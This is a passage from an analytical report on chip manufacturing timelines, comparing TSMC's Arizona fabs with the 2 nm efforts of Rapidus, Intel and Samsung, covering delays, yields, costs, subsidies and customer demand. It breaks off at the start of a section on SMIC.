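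Sources disagree about when fab 2's equipment was due. Focus Taiwan reported in January that TSMC would install equipment in fab 3 during 2026, but TSMC's remarks, as reproduced by SemiWiki, are about fab 2. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gave the fourth quarter as the date for moving equipment into fab 2. By 15 October, TSMC said installation was under way.

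| Fab | Node | Announced | First promised output | Actual or latest date | Announcement to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | May 2020 | 2024 | fourth quarter of 2024 | about 4.5 years |
| 2 | 3 nm | December 2022 | 2026 | third quarter of 2027 | about 4.75 years |
| 3 | 2 nm and beyond | April 2024 | by 2030 | tool move-in September 2027 | probably 4–5.5 years |
| 4 | not firmly set | March 2025 | none | site preparation by July 2026 | unknown |
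| 5 | not firmly set | March 2025 | none | construction began 4 December 2026 | unknown |

Fab 5 has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Based on Chen's date for tool move-in, fab 3 needs about 29 months from the start of construction to reach that stage. At the same pace, fab 5 would receive its machines in spring 2029 and start volume production in 2030 or 2031.

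Fab 1 took two years to go from receiving its first machines to volume production, and with that experience, fab 2 is supposed to take about one. But the total time from announcement to output has not shortened. Construction did not cause fab 2's final delay, since its building was already complete in January 2026 and went months without machines.

TSMC can bring a fab into production faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it said it would add another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Tainan already makes 3 nm chips, and TSMC had presumably done some of the planning before the announcement. Even so, the schedule is about three years shorter than fab 2's, and by the builder Exyte's figures, permits, design and construction would explain only about 19 months of that gap. Much of the rest was probably TSMC's choice, since in early 2024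 it was in no hurry to have more 3 nm capacity in America.

### What went wrong at first

The July 2023 delay came at the stage when crews connect the machines to their utilities. TSMC said that too few local workers had the specialised skills and that it would bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's pipe-fitters' union objected and asked members of Congress to block the visas. TSMC and the state's building unions reached an agreement in December 2023 that included commitments on training, safety and the use of workers from abroad.

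Permits also slowed the project. At a Taiwanese university in January 2025, Wei said that every step had needed a permit and that the work had taken at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Local authorities had no rules for much of what a modern fab contains, so TSMC paid experts to help write them. Wei said this produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million. That is a small sum for a $20 billion fab, but the lost time was expensive. About half of the construction workers came from Texas, which added moving and housing costs.

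Suppliers were slower to come than TSMC had hoped. In 2024 Nikkei reported that several chemical companies, including LCY, Chang Chun and Solvay, had postponed or cut back plants in Arizona as building costs rose. Demand from one fab was also too small to justify the plants. Wei said sulphuric acid cost so much more in America that TSMC shipped it from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Phoenix.

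Taiwanese managers expected long hours and quick answers to calls at night, which many American engineers disliked. The New York Times reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees in mid-2024 had come from Taiwan. Some former employees sued, alleging that TSMC favoured Taiwanese staff, which the company denied.

Some of these problems have eased. The builders have finished two fabs, the local rules are in place, and colleges and unions run courses for technicians. TSMC Arizona employed more than 3,500 people by July 2026, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The planned complex would need about 18,000, so most of the recruiting is still to come. The chemical supply should improve as more fabs open.

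### How engineers copy a process

The best-documented method for moving a chip process to a new plant is Intel's Copy Exactly. Intel developed it after transfers in the 1980s in which new plants took a long time to match the yields of the old ones. Engineers at the new plants had often bought newer machines or adjusted recipes to their own preferences. Each change seemed sensible, but together they produced a different process with its own faults.

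Under Copy Exactly, the new plant has to duplicate everything that could affect the chips, unless copying is physically impossible or a change brings an overwhelming benefit. That covers the model of each machine, its software and spare parts, the purity of gases, and the length and bends of pipes. An engineer who wants to improve something has to get the change accepted at every plant that runs the process.

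Intel was so strict because small losses compound over many steps. If a process has 1,000 steps and 99.99% of the chips survive each one, about 90% survive them all (0.9999^1,000). If slight mismatches lower the survival rate at each step to 99.95%, no single step would look wrong, but only about 61% of the chips would survive the whole process.

TSMC does not publish its transfer procedure in the same detail, but a transfer has to go through much the same stages. The source fab first fixes the version of the process that the new fab will copy. Engineers then match the machines. This takes more than buying the same model, because two machines with identical settings can deposit slightly different films. The engineers run test wafers through both machines, compare the thickness and evenness of the films, and adjust the new machine until the results overlap.

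TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Tainan, many for a year or more, to work in an operating fab, while experienced Taiwanese engineers went to Phoenix to install machines and start production. The Taiwanese engineers have tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise a fault from a wafer-map pattern that a new engineer has never seen.

Engineers next run short sequences of steps, then put qualification wafers through the whole process. They compare the transistors' electrical behaviour with that of transistors made in Taiwan, then compare the yield of a product that both sites make. Chips also undergo weeks of testing under heat and high voltage before customers accept them from the new site.

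A wafer takes about three months to finish, so fab 2's schedule leaves time for perhaps two or three complete rounds of wafers before volume production. That is feasible only if most of the settings are right from the start. Wafers at 3 nm also need more EUV exposures than wafers at 4 nm, so fab 2 is a harder test of copying than fab 1 was.

### Yields, costs and profits

Fab 1 appears to match the yields of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. According to an October 2024 Bloomberg report, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, told a webinar that the fab's yield in trial production was about four percentage points above that of comparable plants in Taiwan. City of Phoenix describes yields since then as comparable to Taiwan's. Both claims come from TSMC, which has not said what chips it compared, and a four-point lead in a trial could be chance. But Apple, AMD and Nvidia buy from the fab,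 and they would know if its yields were poor.

This is strong evidence that most of the experience belongs to the firm rather than the place, as the research on learning suggested. It is weaker evidence about new nodes, because TSMC had made 5 nm-family chips for over four years when Arizona started, and its engineers had already found most of the faults. A fab that received a process in its first year would have to copy it while it was still changing.

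In 2025 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer at under 10%. Both figures are far below Chang's 50% for WaferTech. They are compatible with the claim that a fab costs twice as much to build in America, because that claim applies to the building and machines cost about the same everywhere. If a $20 billion American fab includes $5 billion for the building, and the same building would cost $2.5 billion in Taiwan, the whole fab costs 14% more in America.

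TSMC's accounts suggest a larger gap. According to Wallstreetcn, TSMC expected in October 2026 that its overseas fabs would lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly two percentage points in 2026, and by three to four in later years as more American fabs start up. If those fabs brought in 5% of revenue, for instance, a two-point reduction would mean their margin was 40 points below the rest of the company's. Start-up costs and low early output account for part of the gap, and they recur whenever a new fab opens.

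TSMC can afford higher production costs in Arizona. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so a wafer that sells for $100 costs about $34 to make. Even if production in Arizona cost 50% more, as it did at WaferTech, the margin on that wafer would still be 49%. TSMC can also pass on some of the extra cost because customers can hardly get the Arizona fabs' chips elsewhere, whereas many rivals could supply the ordinary chips WaferTech made.

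TSMC Arizona lost about NT$14.3 billion ($440 million) in 2024 and earned about NT$4.7 billion ($150 million) in the first half of 2025. Its profit fell almost to zero in the next quarter. The journalist Tim Culpan reported that a power failure that September at a plant run by the gas supplier Linde stopped chip production and ruined thousands of wafers. By July 2026 fab 1 was contributing to profits again while still increasing its output, according to Chen.

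TSMC gives the Arizona site's output only as tens of thousands of wafers a month. If fab 1 makes the 20,000 a month that TSMC first planned, that is about an eighth of the company's target for 3 nm alone.

### Is the node lag shrinking?

| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Node lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 (5 nm in 2020) | fourth quarter of 2024 | almost 3 years (4.5 from 5 nm) |
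| 3 nm | fourth quarter of 2022 | third quarter of 2027, if on time | 4.75 years |
| 2 nm | fourth quarter of 2025 | mid-2028 to late 2029, estimated | 2.5–3.75 years |

The 2 nm estimate starts from fab 3's tool move-in in September 2027 and adds either nine months, the shortest time possible for fab 2, or 24 months, the time fab 1 took.

The longer figure for 4 nm is fairer because 4 nm and 5 nm belong to the same generation. By that measure, the lag has not yet improved and grew slightly, from 4.5 years to 4.75. There is reasonably good evidence that the lag will be shorter for 2 nm, since fab 3 is already under construction and customers want its chips. A one-year delay would still leave the lag between 3.5 and 4.75 years, but fab 2 has slipped by more than a year.

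Arizona has also stayed about one generation behind. Taiwan had been making 3 nm chips for two years when Arizona started on 4 nm, and will have been making 2 nm chips for almost two years when Arizona starts on 3 nm. TSMC plans volume production of its next node, A14 (about 1.4 nm), in Taiwan in 2028, around the earliest date for 2 nm production in Arizona.

Arizona's lag behind Taiwan partly reflects when TSMC wants capacity there, rather than how fast it can copy a process. Japanese builders are quick, yet TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is due to make 3 nm chips in 2028, at least five years after Taiwan.

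### Subsidies, tariffs and demand

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States. In November 2024, the government finalised TSMC's share of $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for three fabs that were to cost $65 billion.

The tax credit may matter more than the grants. The act gave chipmakers back 25% of what they spent on a fab and its machines, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. On a $20 billion fab that is up to $7 billion, more than all of TSMC's grants. The credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. Fab 5 broke ground 27 days before that deadline, so TSMC had a good reason to start in December whatever its production plans.

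President Trump added pressure in early 2025 by threatening heavy tariffs on imported chips, and in March TSMC pledged another $100 billion. During talks in January 2026, Focus Taiwan cited a New York Times report that TSMC would commit to at least five fabs as part of a deal to cut the general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. The US and Taiwanese governments announced the deal that month, with $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees.

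Under the agreement's chip terms, a Taiwanese company building a fab in America may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of any special chip tariff. The allowance falls to 1.5 times once the fab is finished. For a fab with a planned capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, that means 75,000 wafers a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards. The company would therefore have an incentive to keep another fab under construction at all times.

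In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credits this deal for TSMC's July pledge. Wei gave a different reason for bringing fab 2 forward, saying American customers had asked for it.

Demand probably explains most of the speed-up in Arizona, while subsidies and tariffs explain why so much of the new capacity is going to America. TSMC does not usually add capacity for a node once it has reached its target, but demand for AI chips led it to do so for 3 nm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). Besides Phoenix, it is adding fabs in Tainan and Kumamoto, which American tariffs can't explain. Grants didn't speed up fab 2 either, since it was still due in 2028 when TSMC received its award.

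Conditions in Taiwan also encourage TSMC to build abroad. Wei has said he worries whether the island's power supply can keep up with the company's expansion. TSMC is also looking beyond Arizona. It has sent a team to Texas and is discussing a role in Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk plans to build there, though Wei insists that TSMC would have to run it. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) describes both ideas as still under evaluation.

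### The $100 billion and the 30%

TSMC's pledged investment totals $265 billion, not the $365 billion that Trump announced at the ceremony for fab 5 on 4 December 2026. Wei said at the ceremony that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, but a company spokesperson told Reuters that Wei meant the pledge he had made in July (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The company gave its total as $265 billion, which matches the Commerce Department's sum in July of $65 billion plus $100 billion plus $100 billion. The White House repeated $365 billion when Reuters asked about the difference.

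Even this plan has no timetable. Analysts asked Wei for one twice in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He replied that the schedule would depend on the market and on customers, and that the money would pay for "four or more" plants, including packaging. TSMC's worldwide budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. If a third of that went to Arizona every year, spending $265 billion there would take almost 13 years. The budget is likely to grow and TSMC has already spent part of the total, but it still looks unlikely to finish before well into the 2030s.

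TSMC's best-known claim about the site is that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona. According to the City of Phoenix, this applies "upon completion of its announced fabs". In late 2026 the share is zero, because fab 3 has no machines yet. The 30% figure also excludes 3 nm, which brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 8% for 2 nm.

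TSMC first gave the 30% figure in April 2025, when it planned to spend $165 billion. It has since added $100 billion, but the figure is the same. Either TSMC has not updated it, or the company is expanding just as fast in Taiwan. The second explanation is quite possible, because TSMC plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Some of those are outside the United States, so Arizona will get less than 30% of the new plants.

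If Taiwan had capacity for 200,000 wafers a month at 2 nm and beyond, Arizona would need about 86,000 to have 30% of the combined total. That is more than four times the capacity originally planned for fab 1. The fabs TSMC has announced could provide that much, but probably not before the mid-2030s.

### What still comes from Taiwan

The largest gap is in advanced packaging. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Blackwell processors (the generation before Rubin) from Phoenix, but the processors had to go to Taiwan to be packaged with their memory. At 0.1 defects per cm², 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 580,000 large AI processors. If a blockade closed Taiwan, these processors would pile up in Arizona until somebody else could package them.

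The packaging company Amkor is building a $7 billion complex near Phoenix and expects to start production in early 2028, more than three years after fab 1 did. TSMC was still applying for a permit for its own first packaging plant there in January 2026. Wei said in July that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed rival methods. TSMC therefore has little spare equipment or staff to send to Arizona, though the same shortage gives it a reason to build wherever it can.

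TSMC's Phoenix site also depends on Taiwan for some chemicals and many of its experienced engineers. Chemical stocks could cover a short supply interruption. In a long one, TSMC would have to find American or Japanese substitutes and qualify each of them, since a slightly different impurity can spoil a wafer.

The Arizona fabs' most lasting dependence on Taiwan is for research. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, but it is developing A14 in Taiwan, and its managers said in January that Taiwan would remain the main production base, according to Statementdog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Without Taiwan, the Arizona fabs could keep making their existing nodes but would have no newer node to copy. Wei says that developing a new node, building capacity for it and raising output now takes five to seven years.

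Taiwan's government reviews large investments abroad and has long expected TSMC to keep its newest process in Taiwan. Under this policy, known as N-1, plants abroad must stay at least one generation behind. In late 2025 an official at Taiwan's science council described a stricter version, N-2, which requires a gap of two generations.

How much the N-2 rule would slow Arizona depends on which node it counts from. If it counts from the newest node in volume production, making 3 nm chips in Phoenix in 2027 would break the rule, since Taiwan will be only one generation ahead. If it counts from the newest node in development, 3 nm is acceptable and 2 nm probably is too. The difference matters most for A14, which TSMC now says it will make in Arizona, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). With a new node every two or three years, counting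 from volume production would keep A14 in Taiwan until about 2032–34, several years after fab 5 could be ready for it.

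## Rapidus, Intel and Samsung at 2 nm

TSMC's fabs in Arizona copy a process that already works and sell to customers TSMC already has. Rapidus, Intel and Samsung are trying to make 2 nm chips outside Taiwan without those advantages. All three have large subsidies and can buy the machines TSMC uses, but they differ greatly in experience, so comparing them helps show whether money and machines are enough. Rapidus has never sold a chip, Intel led the industry for decades but mostly made its own designs, and Samsung has made chips for outside customers for about 20 years.

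### Rapidus: a fab on time, a process behind

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in August 2022. That December it formed a partnership with IBM, which had announced a 2 nm process the year before. But IBM had handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, so it developed the process in a research laboratory and had never used it for volume production. In 2023 and 2024 Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to the laboratory in Albany, New York, and about 80 later returned to Japan to adapt the process for production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

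Rapidus broke ground at Chitose, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, in September 2023. Its first EUV machine arrived in December 2024 and exposed its first wafer on 1 April 2025, when the pilot line began operating. The 19 months from groundbreaking to pilot operation were about average for Japanese fabs in VerWey's data, most of which were far simpler. By then, around 150 engineers were running more than 200 machines, Chiang and Hsiao reported in the trade publication DIGITIMES.

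In July 2025 Rapidus announced its first working prototype. According to Taipei Times (2025), its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said he doubted that anyone else had got EUV lithography working in three months, but he did not say how many of the chips worked. Individual transistors in the prototype behaved as expected, but Rapidus has found it much harder to get the billions of transistors in a processor to work together.

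Its trouble is with SRAM, the fast memory that processors keep on the same chip as their logic. One SRAM cell stores one bit and usually has six transistors, which must match closely or the cell loses its value. An advanced processor has hundreds of millions of these cells. If one cell in a million failed, a chip with 500 million cells would have 500 faulty ones. Designers add spare cells to replace some of them, but a process that makes good individual transistors can still be far from making a usable processor. Engineers also use SRAM to find flaws, because each cell has an address that they can use to locate a failure.

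Rapidus needed stable SRAM by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people said the company still had no working SRAM cell in November. 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) adds that Rapidus was at least several months behind and had trouble keeping dust and particles out of its cleanroom. The same sources thought Rapidus might still succeed after a delay of several years. Rapidus would not discuss technical details but pointed out that a panel of outside experts had found in September that development was progressing.

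These anonymous claims deserve some caution, but they became more believable in early December, when Rapidus abandoned its plan to start making all its 2 nm products at the same time. It still intends to make some chips in the fiscal year ending in March 2028, but others will be delayed until the following fiscal year or later, a spokesperson told Reuters, according to البيان's *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026).

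The later group includes the chips for AI data centres. To design a chip, customers need a process design kit, a set of rules and models that describe what the fab can make. Rapidus had planned to release two kits by March 2027, a standard one for products such as cars and robots and a high-performance one for data centres. It now expects to deliver the standard kit around the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Nikkei report.

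A large chip usually takes more than a year to design once the kit is stable, and the wafers then take three months in the fab. If the high-performance kit does arrive in 2028, it would be optimistic to expect AI chips in volume before 2029, though customers can start work with early versions of the kit.

Rapidus attributes the change to customers, who keep asking for more as AI advances. That can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC and Samsung face the same customers and already make 2 nm chips. Global Times reports that Nikkei also found problems with production technology and slow progress on memory cells. The standard chips need these memory cells (SRAM) too, so their date is also in doubt.

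TSMC's history suggests roughly how long the remaining work could take. In April 2023 TSMC said that, on average, more than half of its 2 nm SRAM test chips worked. It began volume production two and a half years later. If Rapidus reached the same point in the spring of 2027 and then took as long, it would begin volume production in late 2029. Rapidus might be quicker, since TSMC had no reason to rush, or it might announce mass production with yields that TSMC would not accept.

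To learn faster, Rapidus processes every wafer individually, collects data on each one and uses AI models to look for causes of low yield. Most fabs clean or heat many wafers together in some steps, so a wafer often waits for a batch to fill. If Rapidus's method cut the time in the fab from three months to six weeks, its engineers could correct the process about eight times a year instead of four. However, machines that take one wafer at a time usually process fewer per hour, so a fab needs more of them for the same output. Rapidus has not published a yield that would show whether the method works.

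The difficulties fit the pattern in vaccines, where Novavax struggled to transfer a process it had never run at scale. Rapidus's engineers could learn in Albany how IBM makes a 2 nm transistor, but nobody there could teach them to run that process in a busy fab. TSMC's American recruits, by contrast, learned in a Tainan fab that was already making chips for sale.

### What ¥5 trillion would have to earn back

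Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Rapidus needs about ¥5 trillion (roughly $32 billion) to reach stable 2 nm production. The Japanese government had contributed ¥2.454 trillion by April 2026, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026), and plans to raise its contribution to about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028. In February, 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*.

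That leaves a gap of about ¥1.9 trillion. The industry ministry is preparing ¥550 billion in loan guarantees, which could cover less than a third of the gap, and Rapidus would have to repay any guaranteed loans.

Private companies, including Canon, Fujitsu, NTT, SoftBank and Sony (Rapidus, 2026), have supplied only about 5% of the money promised to Rapidus so far. Several of these investors could also be customers. The government bears almost all the risk and seems willing to do so. It can veto major decisions, and it can raise its share of the votes from 11.5% to as much as 60% if the company gets into trouble.

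Rapidus plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. It would charge around $20,000 a wafer, less than TSMC, according to Shilov (2026), in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*. At full capacity, the fab would bring in $6 billion a year. Recovering $32 billion over five years would take $6.4 billion a year, before paying for staff, power or chemicals. Rapidus therefore can't repay the cost of its first fab on the usual schedule even if everything goes well, and it needs the government to write off most of the money.

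The low price may also be less attractive than it looks, because a customer who buys wafers pays for the bad chips as well as the good ones. Suppose TSMC charged $30,000. Rapidus would be cheaper per working chip only if its yield were more than two-thirds of TSMC's. If TSMC had 0.1 defects per cm², its yield on a very large AI processor of 8 cm² would be 45%, so Rapidus would need a yield of at least 30%, or no more than 0.15 defects per cm². For a 1 cm² chip, Rapidus would need a yield of 60%, or no more than about 0.5 defects per cm². Rapidus could therefore save customers money on small chips long before it could compete for large AI processors.

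### Sixty companies and no volume order

In April 2025 Koike said that Rapidus was talking to Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, among others, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. He counted 30 to 40 potential customers and expected fewer than ten to become long-term partners. By February 2026 Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had given price quotes to about ten. But in summer 2026 still no customer had committed to volume orders.

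The AI chip designer Tenstorrent has agreed to develop a chip with Rapidus, but this development project would not fill a fab. In October Rapidus announced 17 partners that will help customers design chips, including the design-software company Synopsys and India's Infosys. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital told Reuters that this was progress but not evidence of demand (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026, *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*).

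A lack of orders did not cause the production delay so far. The government paid for the building and machines regardless, and the SRAM would still be missing with a full order book. Orders matter for the next stage because big customers bring test designs that reveal faults and help pay for the next node. Rapidus planned to begin building a 1.4 nm fab in 2027 and start production there around 2029. It would then be developing 1.4 nm while still trying to make 2 nm work, with far fewer experienced engineers than TSMC.

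### Intel: the same company, with and without orders

Intel has the experience that Rapidus lacks. It invented much of modern chip manufacturing, and its 18A process, which it labels as 1.8 nm, competes with TSMC's 2 nm process. In March 2021 it announced that it would spend $20 billion on two fabs in Arizona and start a business making chips for other companies. It promised that the fabs would begin production in 2024. The first began volume production on 18A in October 2025, and laptops with 18A processors went on sale in early 2026.

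The fab took just over four and a half years from announcement to output, almost exactly as long as TSMC's first two Arizona fabs need. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a new leading-edge fab in the United States takes about that long even for a company that has built there for decades. The fab was about a year late, at least partly because of Intel's 18A process, which Intel had hoped to have ready in the second half of 2024 but which was not ready for volume production then.

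Intel's 18A yield had reached 70% by November 2026, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). How good that is depends on the chip's size. If the figure is for a 1 cm² piece of a laptop processor, the fab has about 0.36 defects per cm², and by the simple yield formula only about 6% of 8 cm² AI processors would work. If it is for a much larger chip, 70% is very good. Designers can also build a large processor from several small chips, which suits Intel's strength in packaging.

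Intel delayed or cancelled its plans elsewhere. In January 2022 it announced two fabs in Ohio, with production from 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the first to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032, saying it wanted to match its spending to demand. In March 2022 it announced a complex in Magdeburg, Germany, due to open in 2027. Germany agreed to provide almost €10 billion of the €30 billion cost, but Intel suspended the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025.

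The comparison is unusually informative because Intel had the same machines and know-how at all these sites. It finished the Arizona fab because its own processors could fill it. The Ohio and Magdeburg fabs depended on sales growth and outside customers that did not come in time. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and even a subsidy covering a third of the cost did not make it worthwhile to build a fab it could not fill.

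In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, by converting grants that it had promised but not yet paid. The deal gave Intel the money sooner but did not bring it any orders. A month earlier Intel had warned investors that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if it could not find a major outside customer. GlobalFoundries was similarly short of customers when it stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018.

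Intel's position has since improved. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said it had signed the first outside customer for 18A (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer will use an improved version, 18A-P, which entered trial production in June. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the size of the order or when production will start (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). Microsoft separately agreed on 18 November to use Intel's packaging for its own chips.

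Intel took more than five and a half years to get from launching its foundry business to this contract. Microsoft had announced in February 2024 that it planned to make a chip on 18A. If Tan is right that the new customer is the first to sign, even Microsoft's public plan was not yet a firm order, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting orders from Rapidus's 60 conversations.

### Samsung: an empty building in Texas

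Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, and planned to start production in the second half of 2024. It had built most of the shell by early 2024 but did not fill it with machines. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung was in no hurry to finish because it had no customers for the fab's output. Samsung had also changed the planned process from 4 nm to 2 nm while it waited, so machines bought for the original schedule might have been the wrong ones.

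Later that month Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract, running through 2033, for Samsung to make its AI6 chip in Taylor. The contract led Samsung to resume preparations at the fab, and in October 2025 the company said it intended to start operations there in 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the next month that he expected AI6 in volume by mid-2028, six and a half years after Samsung announced the fab.

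Spread over 2027 to 2033, the $16.5 billion contract is worth about $2.4 billion a year. At $20,000 a wafer, that would buy about 10,000 wafers a month. Rapidus would need two or three contracts of this size to fill its planned capacity of 25,000 wafers a month.

Samsung lacks orders to fill its empty building partly because its technology had driven customers away. In 2022 Qualcomm moved its main phone processor from Samsung's 4 nm process to TSMC's, and the new version used noticeably less power. Samsung began 3 nm production that June, months before TSMC, using a new kind of transistor whose gate surrounds the channel, but it won few large customers because its yields were poor.

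Samsung's 2 nm process uses the same kind of transistor as its rivals' processes, but Samsung adopted it earlier and has had longer to learn from its mistakes. Samsung does not publish its yields, but Korean press reports put them at about 30% in early 2025 and 50–60% by the end of that year, probably for phone processors. Even a 60% yield on a 1 cm² chip means about 0.5 defects per cm², which is too many for very large AI processors. These figures are for fabs in South Korea, and Samsung still has to replicate the process at its fab in Taylor, Texas.

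Tesla gave production of its previous chip, AI5, to both Samsung and TSMC, which protects it if one of them has trouble. Musk said that Samsung would let Tesla help improve production at Taylor. Few chip designers would want that much involvement or could afford to design a chip for two foundries.

### Terafab is still mainly a plan

Musk has also proposed making chips himself. At Tesla's November 2025 shareholder meeting, he suggested a "Terafab" that would start at about 100,000 wafers a month, four times Rapidus's target and well over half of what TSMC aims for at 3 nm. It is unclear whether construction of a production fab has begun, or whether TSMC or Musk's own companies would run it.

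Who operates Terafab matters more than how large Musk wants it to be. If TSMC ran it, Terafab would be another transplant, and Arizona would be a fair guide to how long it would take. If Musk's companies ran it, they would be new entrants like Rapidus, but with a large advantage, since Tesla's cars and robots could use much of the output. That demand would solve the lack of customers that left Samsung's Taylor fab empty and stopped Intel's Magdeburg project, but it would not help Musk's companies make working SRAM.

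### Which delays came from technology

| Project | Announced | First promised output | Actual or latest known date | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, standard chips | 2022 | 2027 | October 2027 to March 2028, at risk | technology |
| Rapidus, AI chips | 2022 | 2027 | April 2028 or later | technology |
| Intel, Arizona | March 2021 | 2024 | October 2025 | technology, at least in part |
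| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030–31 (set in February 2025) | orders and money |
| Intel, Magdeburg | March 2022 | 2027 | cancelled in July 2025 | orders and money |
| Samsung, Taylor | November 2021 | second half of 2024 | 2026 (set in October 2025) | orders |

A finished fab building with no machines usually lacks orders, while a fully equipped fab that makes no saleable chips has a technical problem. By this test, the longest delays came from a lack of orders. Intel postponed its Ohio project by at least five years and cancelled its Magdeburg project, while its 18A process was about a year late.

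But the two causes are hard to separate over a longer period, because a technical failure can lead to a shortage of orders several years later, even after the company has solved the original problem. Intel had less money for Ohio partly because its earlier processes were years late, which let AMD take sales from it with chips made by TSMC. Taylor was empty at 2 nm partly because Samsung's yields at 3 nm were poor. If Rapidus misses its dates now, it could find it harder to sell 1.4 nm chips later.

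### Why customers stay with TSMC

A chip designer can't send the same files to a different foundry. Each process has its own transistors, spacing rules and wiring, so engineers have to redo the layout, recheck signal timing and buy new masks. A complex 2 nm design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and moving it to another foundry means repeating a large part of the design work. Many companies have too few engineers to do this for two foundries at once.

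Designers also buy ready-made parts of their chips, such as the blocks that connect a processor to its memory, from specialist companies that adapt each block to a particular process. These companies adapt their blocks for TSMC first because most buyers use TSMC, and designers prefer TSMC partly because the blocks are available there. As with the twenty firms in the relocation example, nobody gains by moving first. TSMC has organised these suppliers into a formal programme since 2008 and has tested many of their blocks on real wafers. Rapidus's 17 partners are the start of a similar group, but they can't test a block properly until Rapidus's process is stable.

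The risk of delay can outweigh a lower price. Suppose a chip would earn its designer $2 billion over two years and its wafers would cost $300 million at TSMC. A foundry that charged a third less would save the designer $100 million. If a yield problem delayed the chip by six months, the designer could lose $500 million, so a 20% chance of such a delay would cancel the saving, even before the cost of the redesign. Low yields would also leave the designer with fewer chips to sell, often when demand is highest.

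Designers also worry about losing their place at TSMC. One executive told Okasaka and Nussey that his company could not switch everything to Rapidus, because "if it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC". This fear is reasonable even if TSMC threatens nobody, because when wafers are scarce, another customer will take whatever capacity a company gives up.

The shortage of TSMC capacity also gives its rivals their best opening in years. Akira Minamikawa of the research firm Omdia expects TSMC to keep most of the market, but sees many customers too small or too low on its priority list to get the capacity they want. These companies have less to lose by trying Rapidus. Larger ones can start with a less important product, or with packaging, as Microsoft has done at Intel. Tesla's order in 2025 and Intel's in 2026 suggest that buyers are becoming more willing to try an alternative to TSMC,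 at least one that already makes chips in volume.

Rapidus can't yet benefit from the same shortage because it has no chips to sell. TSMC plans to add 3 nm and 2 nm capacity over the next few years, so AI companies may need another supplier less urgently in 2029 than they do now.

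## SMIC: advanced chips made with imported machines

Unlike Intel and Samsung, which built fabs they could not fill, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has more demand than capacity. US rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, so they need a domestic supplier. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in mid-2026, with 93.7% of its capacity in use. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes its best chips on older lithography machines, mostly from ASML.

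### Engineers from TSMC and Samsung

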